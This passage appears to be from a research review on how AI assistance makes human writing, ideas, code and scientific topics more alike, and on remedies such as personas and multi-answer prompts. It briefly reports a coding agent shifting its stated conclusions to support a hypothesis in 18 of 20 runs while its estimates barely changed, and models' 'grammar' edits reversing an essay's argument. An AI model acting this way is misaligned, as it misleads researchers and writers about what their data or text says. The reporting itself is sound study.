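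Non-native writers in the AI groups could work with GPT-4o in their own language, and 84 of 228 did. Their metaphors, once translated into English, were the most varied, with an average similarity of 0.421, compared with 0.427 for non-native writers who used English and 0.442 for native writers. This is suggestive at best, because non-native writers chose which language to use, and those who chose their own may have differed in other ways.

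Ideation also raised ratings for aptness and quality of explanation among both native and non-native writers, and for novelty and surprise among native writers. Refinement improved native writers' ratings but had no detectable effect on non-native writers' ratings. A non-native writer who cares about ratings therefore has a reason to take the AI's ideas, even if the group would be better off without them. AI personas built from the writers' backgrounds produced more uniform metaphors than any human group did, so replacing the writers altogether would be worse for variety.

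### Autocomplete and cultural style

Autocomplete can supply about half of what people write, even though it seems less intrusive than a list of ideas. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested it on 60 people from India and 58 from the United States. Everyone wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and drafted an email asking their boss for leave. About half received suggestions from GPT-4o of up to ten words at a time. In that group, the suggestions supplied 53% of the text in the Indian participants' essays and 42% in the Americans'.

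With autocomplete, essays became more alike within each country, and even more so between countries. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (*d* = 0.44). To see which country's essays changed more, Agarwal and colleagues compared writers who had AI in one country with writers who did not in the other. AI moved Indian essays closer to unaided American ones (*d* = 0.22) more than it moved American essays closer to unaided Indian ones (*d* = 0.12). Their significance tests treat every pair of essays as a separate observation, although each essay appears in dozens of pairs, so the results are less certain than the tiny *p*-values suggest.

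Agarwal and colleagues found further support for this by training a simple classifier to tell which country an essay came from. Its accuracy was 90.6% on essays written without AI and 83.5% on essays written with it. On the emails, which give a writer little occasion to mention Indian food or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, only slightly better than the 55% that always guessing "India" would have achieved on the AI-assisted emails. Corrected grammar does not seem to explain the drop, because AI did not significantly reduce grammatical errors in the Indian essays.

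AI assistance changed how people described their topics more visibly than which topics they chose. The first food that GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Sushi appeared in three of the 36 Indian essays written with AI and in none of the 24 written without it. The share choosing an Indian public figure was 54% without AI and 44% with it, while the share choosing Christmas was 12.5% without AI and 13.9% with it. These numbers are too small to establish a shift in topics. Two essays on Diwali show a difference in description that a count of festivals would miss. The unaided writer described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while the AI-assisted writer mentioned family gatherings and a time "filled with happiness and warmth".

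Variety within a single essay can increase even as differences between groups of writers shrink. AI raised the proportion of distinct words in the Indian participants' essays until it matched the Americans', which removed one of the differences between the two groups.

### After the AI is withdrawn

If AI changes only the text it helps with, variety should return once people stop using it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 university students in China through a week of creative tasks. All worked unaided on day 1, about half used ChatGPT from day 2 to day 6, and all worked unaided again on day 7 and in a follow-up on day 30.

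When asked to list uses for an object, the two groups gave equally varied answers on day 1. While one group had ChatGPT, its answers were more similar to one another than the other group's, with average similarity higher by 0.09 to 0.16. The gap was 0.03 on day 7 and 0.06 on day 30. Most of the convergence disappeared once the group no longer had ChatGPT, but some remained a month later, after the gains in rated creativity had largely disappeared.

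This result needs replication. The follow-up used a single object, a sponge, and the effect doubled between day 7 and day 30, when it should have shrunk if it was wearing off. Some of the remaining similarity may also have come from phrasing the students picked up from ChatGPT, not from thinking more alike. Liu and colleagues counted the strings of characters that answers had in common, and on day 30 the former ChatGPT users still shared more of them (2.3 on average against 1.5).

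Liu and colleagues' data also include a real example of the earlier case of four people with one list. The average student with ChatGPT named 30% to 61% more kinds of use per day than the average student without it, but the group's ideas were less diverse collectively. On day 7, the number of kinds the average student named was back to normal.

In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), people also listed uses for objects, some with help from a language model, and then everyone continued alone. Here, however, each assisted person's ideas became less varied from one assisted round to the next, whether the model gave them ideas or only strategies for finding ideas. The variety of unassisted people's ideas stayed steady or rose slightly. In the later unaided rounds, some of the people who had used the model went on producing similar ideas. The two experiments may disagree because a count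 of categories rises when someone lists more ideas, which ChatGPT makes easy, even if those ideas are closer together.

De Rooij and Biskjaer pooled the few studies that tested people again after they had used AI and also found some carry-over, though they call this evidence preliminary.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what the AI supplied and in what people without AI could see.

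| Experiment | What people without AI could see | What the AI supplied | Collective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser | Only the task | Story ideas on request | Fell |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Earlier participants' ideas | Many of the example ideas | Rose |
| Dong and Yakura, ideation | Only the task | Metaphors and explanations | Fell |
| Dong and Yakura, refinement | Only the task | Explanations | Fell for explanations, no clear change for metaphors |
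| Agarwal and colleagues | Only the task | The next few words | Fell |

Whether AI makes people's ideas more alike probably depends most on how they would work without it. People who work separately, such as novelists, start from different memories and experiences, so suggestions from one AI system make their ideas more alike. In a brainstorming meeting, people see each other's ideas and are already converging, and there the same system can make their ideas more varied.

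Another explanation, from Ashkinaze and colleagues, is that their participants only saw AI ideas, while people in most other experiments worked actively with an AI system. That may be part of the reason, but it can't be all of it, because Doshi and Hauser's writers could not converse with GPT-4 or paste its ideas into their stories, and their stories still became more alike.

The type of task doesn't fully explain the differing results either. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked for uses of everyday objects, and de Rooij and Biskjaer found weaker convergence in open-ended tasks like this one. But when Liu and colleagues' students did the same sort of task with ChatGPT, their answers became more alike.

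Experiments also tend to compare a group without AI with a group in which nearly everyone uses it. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) examines the cases in between. When all AI users rely on the same agent, collective diversity declines as the share of people using it grows. More varied agents and more detailed interaction with them help preserve diversity. Ashkinaze and colleagues, however, found that more AI increased variety. Both findings could hold if AI ideas replaced people's independent ideas in the first study and interrupted imitation in the second.

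An experiment could test this by having some people work alone and others see each other's ideas, with and without AI suggestions in each case. It would also need a group that sees new ideas from strangers. Ashkinaze and colleagues had no such group, so ideas from any outsider might have added as much variety as they credit to ChatGPT.

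## Outside the laboratory, is it ideas that converge or only wording?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, published prose and code have become more alike in wording and style. Evidence that the ideas in them have also converged is weaker and more mixed. The most careful study of code finds no clear sign that ideas have converged. But AI edits can change an essay's argument, and scientific papers that use AI cover a slightly narrower range of topics than other papers.

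Wording and ideas can converge separately, and convergence in ideas matters more for whether AI narrows people's options. If restaurant critics all start writing in the same polished style but go on recommending different dishes, readers still hear about as many dishes as before. Readers have fewer options to consider if the critics all recommend the same dish, even if each critic keeps a distinct style.

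Embeddings don't cleanly separate similar ideas from similar wording. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives an example from people's ideas for getting fitter. One person suggested eating more fruit and vegetables daily and another suggested eating plenty of fruit every day, but the two ideas had a similarity of only 0.37. A language model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. Many of the laboratory experiments on writing and brainstorming used embeddings, so some of the convergence they found may have been in wording.

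### Coding contests and the number 42

Wording and ideas are easier to tell apart in code than in prose, because programmers can write the same method with quite different names. Burtch studied Kaggle, a website that runs contests in which everyone uses machine learning to solve the same problem. The sample contained 61,565 Python submissions that 28,926 people made public between 2019 and mid-2026, across 285 contests. Burtch compared submissions only with others in the same contest.

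The clearest change was in a choice that hardly matters, the number used as a random seed. Programs that use chance, for instance to split data at random, often start from a seed so that anyone who reruns them gets the same result. Almost any number will do, but many programmers have long picked 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Before ChatGPT's release, the share of seeded submissions that used 42 was rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month. Afterwards it rose by about 1.2 points a month, reaching 91.9% in May 2026.

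Two people can use the same seed and solve a problem in different ways. To compare the rest of the code, Burtch masked the seeds, removed the comments and measured similarity in two ways. One measure, TF-IDF, counts the names, commands and other elements in a program, singly and in adjacent pairs, and gives more weight to those found in few programs. It captures syntax, the literal text of the code. The other uses embeddings from voyage-code-3, a model built to find code that does a particular job, and should capture the programmer's approach.

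Burtch checked the measures of syntax and approach on 25 test programs, which combined five machine learning methods with five ways of naming variables. Programs with the same method but different names were 0.75 apart in syntax but 0.03 apart in approach. Programs with the same names but different methods were 0.10 apart in syntax and 0.27 apart in approach. The two measures therefore capture different things, at least when the methods differ as clearly as these did.

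For each contest, Burtch calculated the effective rank of the submissions and the mean pairwise distance between them. The table shows how much the monthly trend in each measure changed after ChatGPT's release, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Change in monthly trend | Syntax | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | −0.0017 (−0.0029 to −0.0005) | −0.0007 (−0.0021 to 0.0006) |
| Effective rank | −0.160 (−0.239 to −0.081) | 0.044 (−0.019 to 0.106) |

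Syntax converged on both measures, distance and effective rank. Its distance fell by an estimated total of about 0.07 from 0.78 between ChatGPT's release and mid-2026. Burtch detected no convergence in approach. The effective-rank result is good evidence that approaches lost much less variety than syntax did, if they lost any. The distance result is less conclusive, because its interval includes a decline as fast as the one estimated for syntax.

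An influx of newcomers who rely on AI does not seem to explain the pattern, because people who had taken part before ChatGPT's release also converged in syntax but not in approach.

### Choices people keep and choices they leave to the AI

Burtch suggests that contestants specify the choices they care about, such as which algorithm to use, and leave the rest to an AI assistant, so those choices stay varied while the rest converge on the model's defaults. A breakdown of the code supports this explanation. Variable names and commands for loading data and drawing charts converged, but calls to machine learning algorithms showed no significant change. Dong and Yakura's experiment with metaphors is also consistent with the explanation, since the only text that clearly became more alike was the text GPT-4o helped write.

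However, Burtch had no record of what contestants asked their assistants to do, so the study can't show directly which choices contestants made themselves. Kaggle's leaderboards also reward finding a method that others missed, which could keep approaches varied even among contestants who ask an AI for a method. The names of software libraries converged as fast as variable names, even though the choice of library can be part of the approach and not just the wording.

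If the interpretation is right, approaches should converge wherever people leave them to the AI too. Burtch gives the example of a developer who wants a bug fixed and doesn't care how. Such cases are probably more common in routine software work than in a contest, so the Kaggle result may not apply to routine work.

The main analysis shows that the trend changed after ChatGPT's release, but not why. To investigate the cause, Burtch trained a classifier to recognize comments written by language models. In contests where the share of submissions with such comments was ten percentage points higher, the average distance between submissions was 0.017 lower in syntax and 0.009 lower in approach (p = 0.028 for approach). The result for approach is some evidence against the conclusion that only syntax converged. These figures adjust for each contest's topic, size and prize, but they are still associations,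 and contests may differ in other ways.

Convergence can do harm even when each submission looks good. During a Kaggle contest, a public leaderboard scores entries on one set of test data, and the final ranking uses another set that competitors can't see. Across 129 contests, scores fell further from the first set to the second when the published submissions took more similar approaches. This would happen if many competitors had fitted their models too closely to the same visible data. Similarity in syntax had a slightly weaker relationship with the drop in scores, which was not quite significant (p = 0.06), but contests with similar approaches also tended to have similar syntax, so Burtch could not separate the two effects.

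### Writing style since ChatGPT

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 880,000 texts and concluded that AI makes writing styles more alike while preserving meaning. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. The study used different kinds of evidence for the claim about style and the claim about meaning.

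Most of the texts were stories from Reddit, local news articles from Patch and computer science abstracts from a preprint server. The researchers scored how complex each text's language was and tracked how much the scores varied from month to month. After ChatGPT's release, this variation began to fall, or fell faster, in all three sources. It was already falling in the abstracts, where the decline became almost three times as steep. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a press summary, also reports an immediate, sharp drop when ChatGPT appeared, but the study's estimates show one only in local news.

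This part of the study can't establish that AI caused the decline. Sourati and colleagues tested whether the share of texts that a detector labelled as AI-written helped predict later variation in style. It did for abstracts and Reddit stories, but not for local news. This method, called Granger causality, tests forecasting rather than cause, so a third factor that influenced both AI use and style could produce the same result.

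The evidence on meaning comes from an experiment in which Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 abstracts and 1,000 Reddit stories from before ChatGPT's release. In most cases, the variation in complexity fell by between a fifth and a half. Across all the rewrites, 87% of the similarity scores between a rewrite and its original were above 0.95.

Here AI caused the change in style, because nothing else had happened to the texts. But the experiment covers only people who finish a draft and then ask AI to polish it, not those who ask a chatbot for a plot first. The researchers also did not measure whether the plots of Reddit stories became more alike after 2022. The finding that style converges while meaning holds is therefore about AI editing, and we can't assume it applies to everything people now write with AI.

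A uniform style can also hide a writer's traits. After the models rewrote texts by authors whose age, politics or personality was known, classifiers predicted these traits less accurately and misclassified Republican authors as Democrats more often.

### Edits that change the argument

An edit can keep nearly all of a text and still change its conclusion. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021. Each student had revised their essay after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the results with the students' own revisions.

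On a map made from embeddings, the students' revisions were small and went in many directions. The models' revisions were larger and mostly went in the same direction, even when the prompt asked only for minimal edits or corrected grammar. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to a claim that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages.

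The models caused these changes, but the students never saw the edits and might have rejected some of them. Part of the shared direction may be style, because the models made the essays more formal and cut the use of pronouns by roughly half. The changed conclusions are better evidence that the models changed content, but they come from examples, so it is unclear how common they are.

These results are more compatible with the high similarity scores in Sourati and colleagues' experiment than they first appear. Changing "not ready" to "not ready until" reverses an essay's outlook but alters very few words, so an embedding of the whole text might barely change. The texts also differ, since an argument has a conclusion that can be lost and a Reddit story may not have one.

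Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a randomized experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to GPT-4o mini. About half of those 55 had the model write a large part of the essay, and the share of neutral essays in this group was 69% higher than among people without AI. These heavy users felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as the people who wrote alone. People who used the model lightly wrote essays much like the unaided ones.

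The study assigned access to AI at random, but participants chose how much to use it. Heavy users may have had weaker opinions about money to begin with, or less interest in the task, so the 69% figure doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would isolate that effect.

A third analysis, by Abdulhai and colleagues, examined professional judgement in peer reviews for ICLR, a major machine learning conference. They found about 9,000 papers with one human review and one that a detector classed as AI-generated. The AI reviews gave slightly higher scores (4.43 on average, against 4.13) and were more than twice as likely to comment on reproducibility. Human reviewers commented more on clarity and relevance. Because both reviews covered the same paper, differences between papers can't explain the gap, but reviewers who use AI may differ from those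 who don't.

### Student essays and the effect of the prompt

Whether AI editing makes essays more alike also depends on what the writer asks for. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini rewrite each of 1,375 student essays in three ways and write another 1,375 from scratch. GPT-5 then scored all 6,875 essays, including the originals, from 1 to 5 on several structural features. The table shows how much the variance of three of these scores changed compared with the students' originals.

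| What the prompt asked for | Cohesion | Depth of argument | Range of perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the essay | −78% | −47% | +30% |
| Strengthen the argument and add counterarguments | −68% | +89% | +4% |
| Rewrite it freely | −69% | −52% | +46% |

The essays became more similar in cohesion, or how well their parts connect, whichever prompt was used. With the simplest prompt, the least cohesive third of the essays rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07, and the most cohesive third rose from 3.49 to 4.12. Many teachers would welcome this change, since the least cohesive essays improved most. Depth of argument became more varied only when the prompt gave specific instructions about it.

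The perspective scores don't measure which perspectives an essay contains, so the rising variance that Inoshita and colleagues treat as diversification may not mean that the ideas became more varied. Two essays that score 3 might discuss the same viewpoints or different ones. If GPT-5 mini added the same counterargument to half of the essays, the variance could rise while the ideas became more alike. The original scores were also bunched near the bottom of the scale, at 1.62 on average, so they had little room to vary before the rewriting.

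The design isolates the effect of AI rewriting because it compares each essay with its own rewrite. It provides less evidence about students' thinking, because no student chose the prompts or decided which changes to accept.

### Which topics scientists study

Scientific papers provide evidence on ideas at a much larger scale. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model classified 310,957 of them (0.75%) as using AI. Most of these relied on older machine learning methods, such as image classifiers, and few used chatbots.

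To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned papers into embeddings and drew equal samples of 1,000 papers with and without AI. They defined a sample's knowledge extent as the distance from its average position to its most distant paper:

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

where pᵢ is the embedding of paper *i* and *c* is the average of the sample. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. The gap appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of their subfields. A single unusual paper can determine the extent of a sample, but entropy, which depends on all the papers, was lower for AI papers too.

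The likely reason is that AI methods need data. AI papers clustered in areas with plenty of it, while a topic's existing popularity, impact and funding were almost unrelated to how much AI its researchers used. Scientists who wanted to use AI therefore had fewer topics on which it worked well. This differs from the writing experiments, because the AI didn't suggest the same topics to everyone. Scientists also had reasons to use AI, since researchers who did published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations.

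Hao and colleagues describe the result as AI shrinking the range of topics that science studies, but their comparison doesn't establish that. Papers that share any one method, such as electron microscopy, might cover a narrower range of topics than other papers even if the method hadn't narrowed science as a whole. AI papers could even add topics that nobody would otherwise have studied. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully identify cause and effect, and their findings aren't based on a change in trend after ChatGPT's release.

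*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers that use AI tend to be more novel, and that how much more depends on how researchers use it. This is also an association, and it doesn't necessarily conflict with a narrower range of topics, since each paper can combine ideas in a new way even if the papers as a group cover similar topics.

### Forty AI analyses of one question

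Researchers studying the same topic can analyse it in different ways. In an earlier project, 73 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave this task to two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams.

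Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for the human teams. These figures measure individual breadth. Jaccard similarity, the number of choices two models share divided by the number that appear in either, is a better guide to collective diversity. The median similarity between two models was about 0.45 for both the human teams and Claude Code, but 0.70 for Codex. Alizadeh and colleagues say that Codex matched the human teams' methodological diversity, which is true of the number of models it tried, but its models were much more alike.

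The agents widened some choices and narrowed others. Every plan from both agents included a comparison of different sources of immigration data, which no human plan mentioned. But half of Claude Code's runs used the same set of 13 countries, compared with a quarter of the human teams. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones.

The agents' conclusions could be easier to steer than their estimates. When the prompt asked for the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code reported support for it in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, although its estimates barely changed. Codex's conclusions changed much less. Researchers who share an expectation could therefore get the same conclusion from an agent even if its methods vary.

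The study compares agents working alone with people working alone on a single question, so it doesn't show how AI changes the choices of researchers who use it. It is better evidence about researchers who delegate the whole task. It suggests that 20 laboratories that each handed the question to Claude Code would differ in method about as much as 20 human teams, while 20 that handed it to Codex would differ a good deal less.

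## Why do AI systems suggest similar things, and can that be changed?

Language models tend to give the most typical answer, and preference tuning strengthens this tendency. A model also draws on the same knowledge for everyone, whereas each person knows something different. Better prompts, varied personas and a second assistant can restore some of the lost variety. Few studies compare models' answers with people's answers to the same questions, so it is less clear how uniform the models' answers are to begin with.

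### Likely words and familiar answers

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software picks one at random, favoring likelier words. This process alone need not make the model's answers less varied than people's. If 60 out of 100 people would compare time to a river, a model that matched them perfectly would make that comparison in about 60 out of 100 answers, and its answers would be as varied as theirs.

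Preference tuning makes common answers even more common. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the loss of variety to typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to favour familiar text, and reports finding this bias in the data used for tuning.

Even a modest bias can have a large effect. Tuning commonly maximizes the raters' average score minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. Suppose several answers are equally good, but raters add α ln *p* to the score of an answer that had probability *p* in the original model. The best tuned model then gives each answer a probability proportional to

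p^(1 + α/β)

If α equals β, three answers that started at 60%, 30% and 10% end up at 78%, 20% and 2%.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which each stage of tuning, from training on sample answers to preference tuning, reduced variety further. It also cites a finding that a tuned version of Llama 2 put more than 60% of its probability on 5 when asked for a random number between 1 and 10. GPT-4o may choose 7 more than 60% of the time. Both models give repetitive answers, but their most common answers differ, so repetition within models doesn't have to mean similarity between them.

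Narrowing can be useful when some answers are better than others. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) compared AI output with human work of the kind that models learn from. GPT-4 solved programming problems with a smaller range of algorithms than people did, but its output favoured correct and efficient solutions. Narrowing was harmful in book reviews. When people's reviews were averaged for each book, sentiment ranged from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), while the averages for a tuned Llama 2 were mostly above 0.85. Someone using the AI reviews to choose a novel would learn little about which novels readers disliked.

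Wu and colleagues found that changing a model's temperature was not enough to restore variety. Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities of the possible next words. Because this setting acts on one word at a time, high values tend to make the text incoherent before they make the ideas varied.

### A hundred sessions and a hundred people

Each person knows a small and unusual part of what humanity knows. Deng and colleagues suggest that if people are inventing fitness products, a birdwatcher might propose a hiking app that follows migrating birds, and a software engineer might propose a workout game. A language model has learned from text by both kinds of people, but every session starts from the same pool of knowledge.

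Pooling matters most in combination with tuning. A hundred people can each have a different favourite idea, but if a hundred sessions each give the model's most likely idea, they all give the same one. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found a sharp fall in variety when each session with GPT-4o produced just one product idea. This is close to what happens when many people each ask a chatbot once. A model writing a list can avoid repeating what is already on it, but a new session has no record of what other people received.

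Lists of ideas from a model are also prone to what psychologists call fixation, because the model generates each idea from text that includes the earlier ones. A smart device that tracks progress, for example, may lead to several more gadgets with sensors and apps. Deng and colleagues cite research showing that people fixate too. Product developers who had seen existing products came up with fewer and less novel ideas, and in another experiment people borrowed from examples even when told not to. So when someone anchors on an AI system's first good suggestion, as the writers in Doshi and Hauser's study seem to have done, their own fixation adds to the model's.

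### How alike are rival models?

Asking a different chatbot may not help much if chatbots give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, repeating each request 50 times per model, and compared embeddings of the answers. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe some iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching".

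Jiang and colleagues suggest that rival companies may get training data from some of the same sources, or that some models may have been trained on other models' output. The companies disclose too little about their training to settle the question.

These similarity scores are far higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, partly because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the similarity between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, so the lowest average between models is about what answers with different ideas would score.

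Some real convergence remains. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, despite a sampling method meant to increase variety in that test. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes unrelated answers as only a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

Nobody yet knows how people's answers to these requests would compare with the models'. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river. People might mention a river nearly as often, since the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

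### What people learn from chatbots and from a web search

Evidence on factual information does have an outside comparison. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested 27 systems released between late 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. They used 200 prompts per topic, split the replies into 70 million claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. They then used entropy to calculate the effective number of different claims for each topic.

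Variety rose over time in three of the four model families, with the largest increases in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 was the most varied system, with an average of 2,621 effective claims, but up to 40 pages from a Google search contained 3,110. The search results were 18.7% more varied than GPT-5's replies, so GPT-5 was about 16% less varied than search. The University of Copenhagen's press release about the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), mistakenly says GPT-5 was 18.7% less varied. Wright and colleagues think the real gap is at least this large because their sample of search results was less complete.

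The comparison is about collective diversity, since hardly anyone reads 40 pages or sends 200 prompts on one topic. It doesn't measure whether one person learns more from a single reply or from the first web page they open. Wright and colleagues also counted claims without checking whether they were true, so some of the extra variety in search results could come from errors.

Better models do not automatically give more varied answers. Compared with medium-sized models, large models produced about 186 fewer effective claims on average, while small models produced 219 more. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more and so give more predictable answers. For five of eight countries, the replies also reflected English Wikipedia's account of the country's people and history significantly more than the local-language Wikipedia's.

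### When everyone trusts the same good advice

Shared advice can do harm even when it is more accurate than the advice it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show this with a model of hiring. Each firm ranks the candidates with its own evaluator or uses an algorithm that gives every firm the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

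In this example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. An evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire. It assumes that each wrongly ordered pair divides a ranking's probability by 2 for the evaluators and by 2.15 for the algorithm.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
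|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.230 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.272 | 1.233 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each gets 1.233 on average, less than the 1.241 each would get if both used their own evaluators. If the shared ranking puts the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person, which happens 12.9% of the time. With separate evaluators, one firm may spot a candidate the other has underrated, so the best candidate goes unhired 11.6% of the time.

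The size of this loss varies. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three firms and four candidates, it is trivial (0.551 against 0.552), while in another it is about 4%. A sufficiently accurate algorithm leaves everyone better off, and under one standard model of ranking errors the problem never arises. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) have since proved that firms that choose their advice selfishly still get at least half the greatest total value they could achieve. The proof assumes that no candidate has negative value and that each source of advice is more likely to order any two candidates correctly than wrongly. This result is reassuring, although losing half the value would still be serious.

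### When models learn from their users

People's writing can also influence later models, because developers may train them on text that people wrote with AI. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model this feedback loop for writing style. Each writer has a preferred style *r* and gradually moves towards

(1 − λ)r + λq

where *q* is the assistant's style and λ, between 0 and 1, is the pressure to conform to it. If λ is the same for everyone, the writers end up as follows.

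| Assistant | What writers converge to | Share of the difference between two writers that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shared and fixed | A mix of their own style and the assistant's original style | 1 − λ |
| Shared and retrained on users' writing | A mix of their own style and the users' average style | 1 − λ |
| Personalized and retrained | A separate style for each writer and assistant | (1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ) |

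Here ρ is the share of each personalized assistant's retraining that comes from its own user's writing. If λ is 0.5 and ρ is two-thirds, a shared assistant preserves half of the differences between writers, while personalized assistants preserve three-quarters. In simulations with 100 writers, the final diversity score rose from 0.057 when ρ was 0 to 0.171 when ρ was 1.

In Thejaswi and colleagues' model, retraining a shared assistant changes the style that everyone moves towards but doesn't bring the writers any closer together. This may be too optimistic, because the retrained assistant in the model reproduces its users' average style perfectly, whereas in research they cite, models trained on AI output lost rare material. The model also covers only style, not ideas. Personalization might preserve differences between people while giving each person less that is new to them.

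Writers in this model face much the same conflict as the firms. Conforming makes a writer's work easier to read, but it also makes other writers less distinctive. Suppose readability has a weight of 3, and staying true to one's own style and standing out from others each have a weight of 1. Each writer then chooses a λ of two-thirds, although one-half would be best for the group.

### Asking for more than one answer

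The easiest remedies change only the prompt. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking the model for several answers and their probabilities. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Because the user asks for five jokes, the model can't satisfy the request with a single typical one.

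The probabilities themselves may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared prompts on simple questions with many possible answers, letting each model give up to 50. GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the answers when asked to list them all, but 84.3% when it also had to give probabilities. For a small Llama model, adding probabilities raised coverage slightly, from 88.6% to 89.8%. The main drawback of asking for several answers is that the user has to read and compare them.

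Rewording a request can also help, though it may change the wording of the answers more than the ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative prompts for metaphors on 12 topics. In the most effective one, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. This raised the effective rank of the pooled answers from 43.7 to 120.2, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance. Among answers that fitted a single idea, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. They did not establish whether the metaphors were good.

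### Varied personas

Personas are meant to offset the way a model pools its knowledge. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* (2026) reports a new version of Doshi and Hauser's story experiment. The researchers generated 300 plots using ten varied personas instead of one prompt per topic, and people then wrote stories with or without access to the plots. Stories written with access were no less varied than unaided ones, and there was some evidence that they were more varied when writers had one plot. Whoever designs the prompts does the extra work, and writers need not do anything differently.

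Deng and colleagues predicted that ordinary personas, such as a college student who loves Zumba, would work better than famous innovators. Text about Elon Musk often mentions Steve Jobs, so prompts naming either man may lead a model to similar ideas. Ordinary personas did make sessions differ more from one another, but they increased fixation within each session. Deng and colleagues countered the fixation by having the model write short titles, revise them to be more different, and then expand them into full ideas. Together, the two techniques produced more varied ideas than people did.

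*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* also found that this stepwise method helped, but people working without AI still produced the most varied ideas. The results may differ because Deng and colleagues combined the method with personas and compared meanings instead of embeddings, and embeddings can exaggerate the variety of human ideas. However, personas were not enough to restore variety in Wu and colleagues' book reviews or in Dong and Yakura's metaphors.

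### Training and retrieval

Developers can address preference tuning more directly by rewarding variety during training. *PRISM* (2026) describes methods that give extra credit for rare answers or for answers that differ in meaning, and others that penalize a model more heavily for dropping answers it used to give. Adding varied examples isn't enough if training still pushes the model towards one dominant pattern. Too much variety, however, leads to random, unhelpful responses, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

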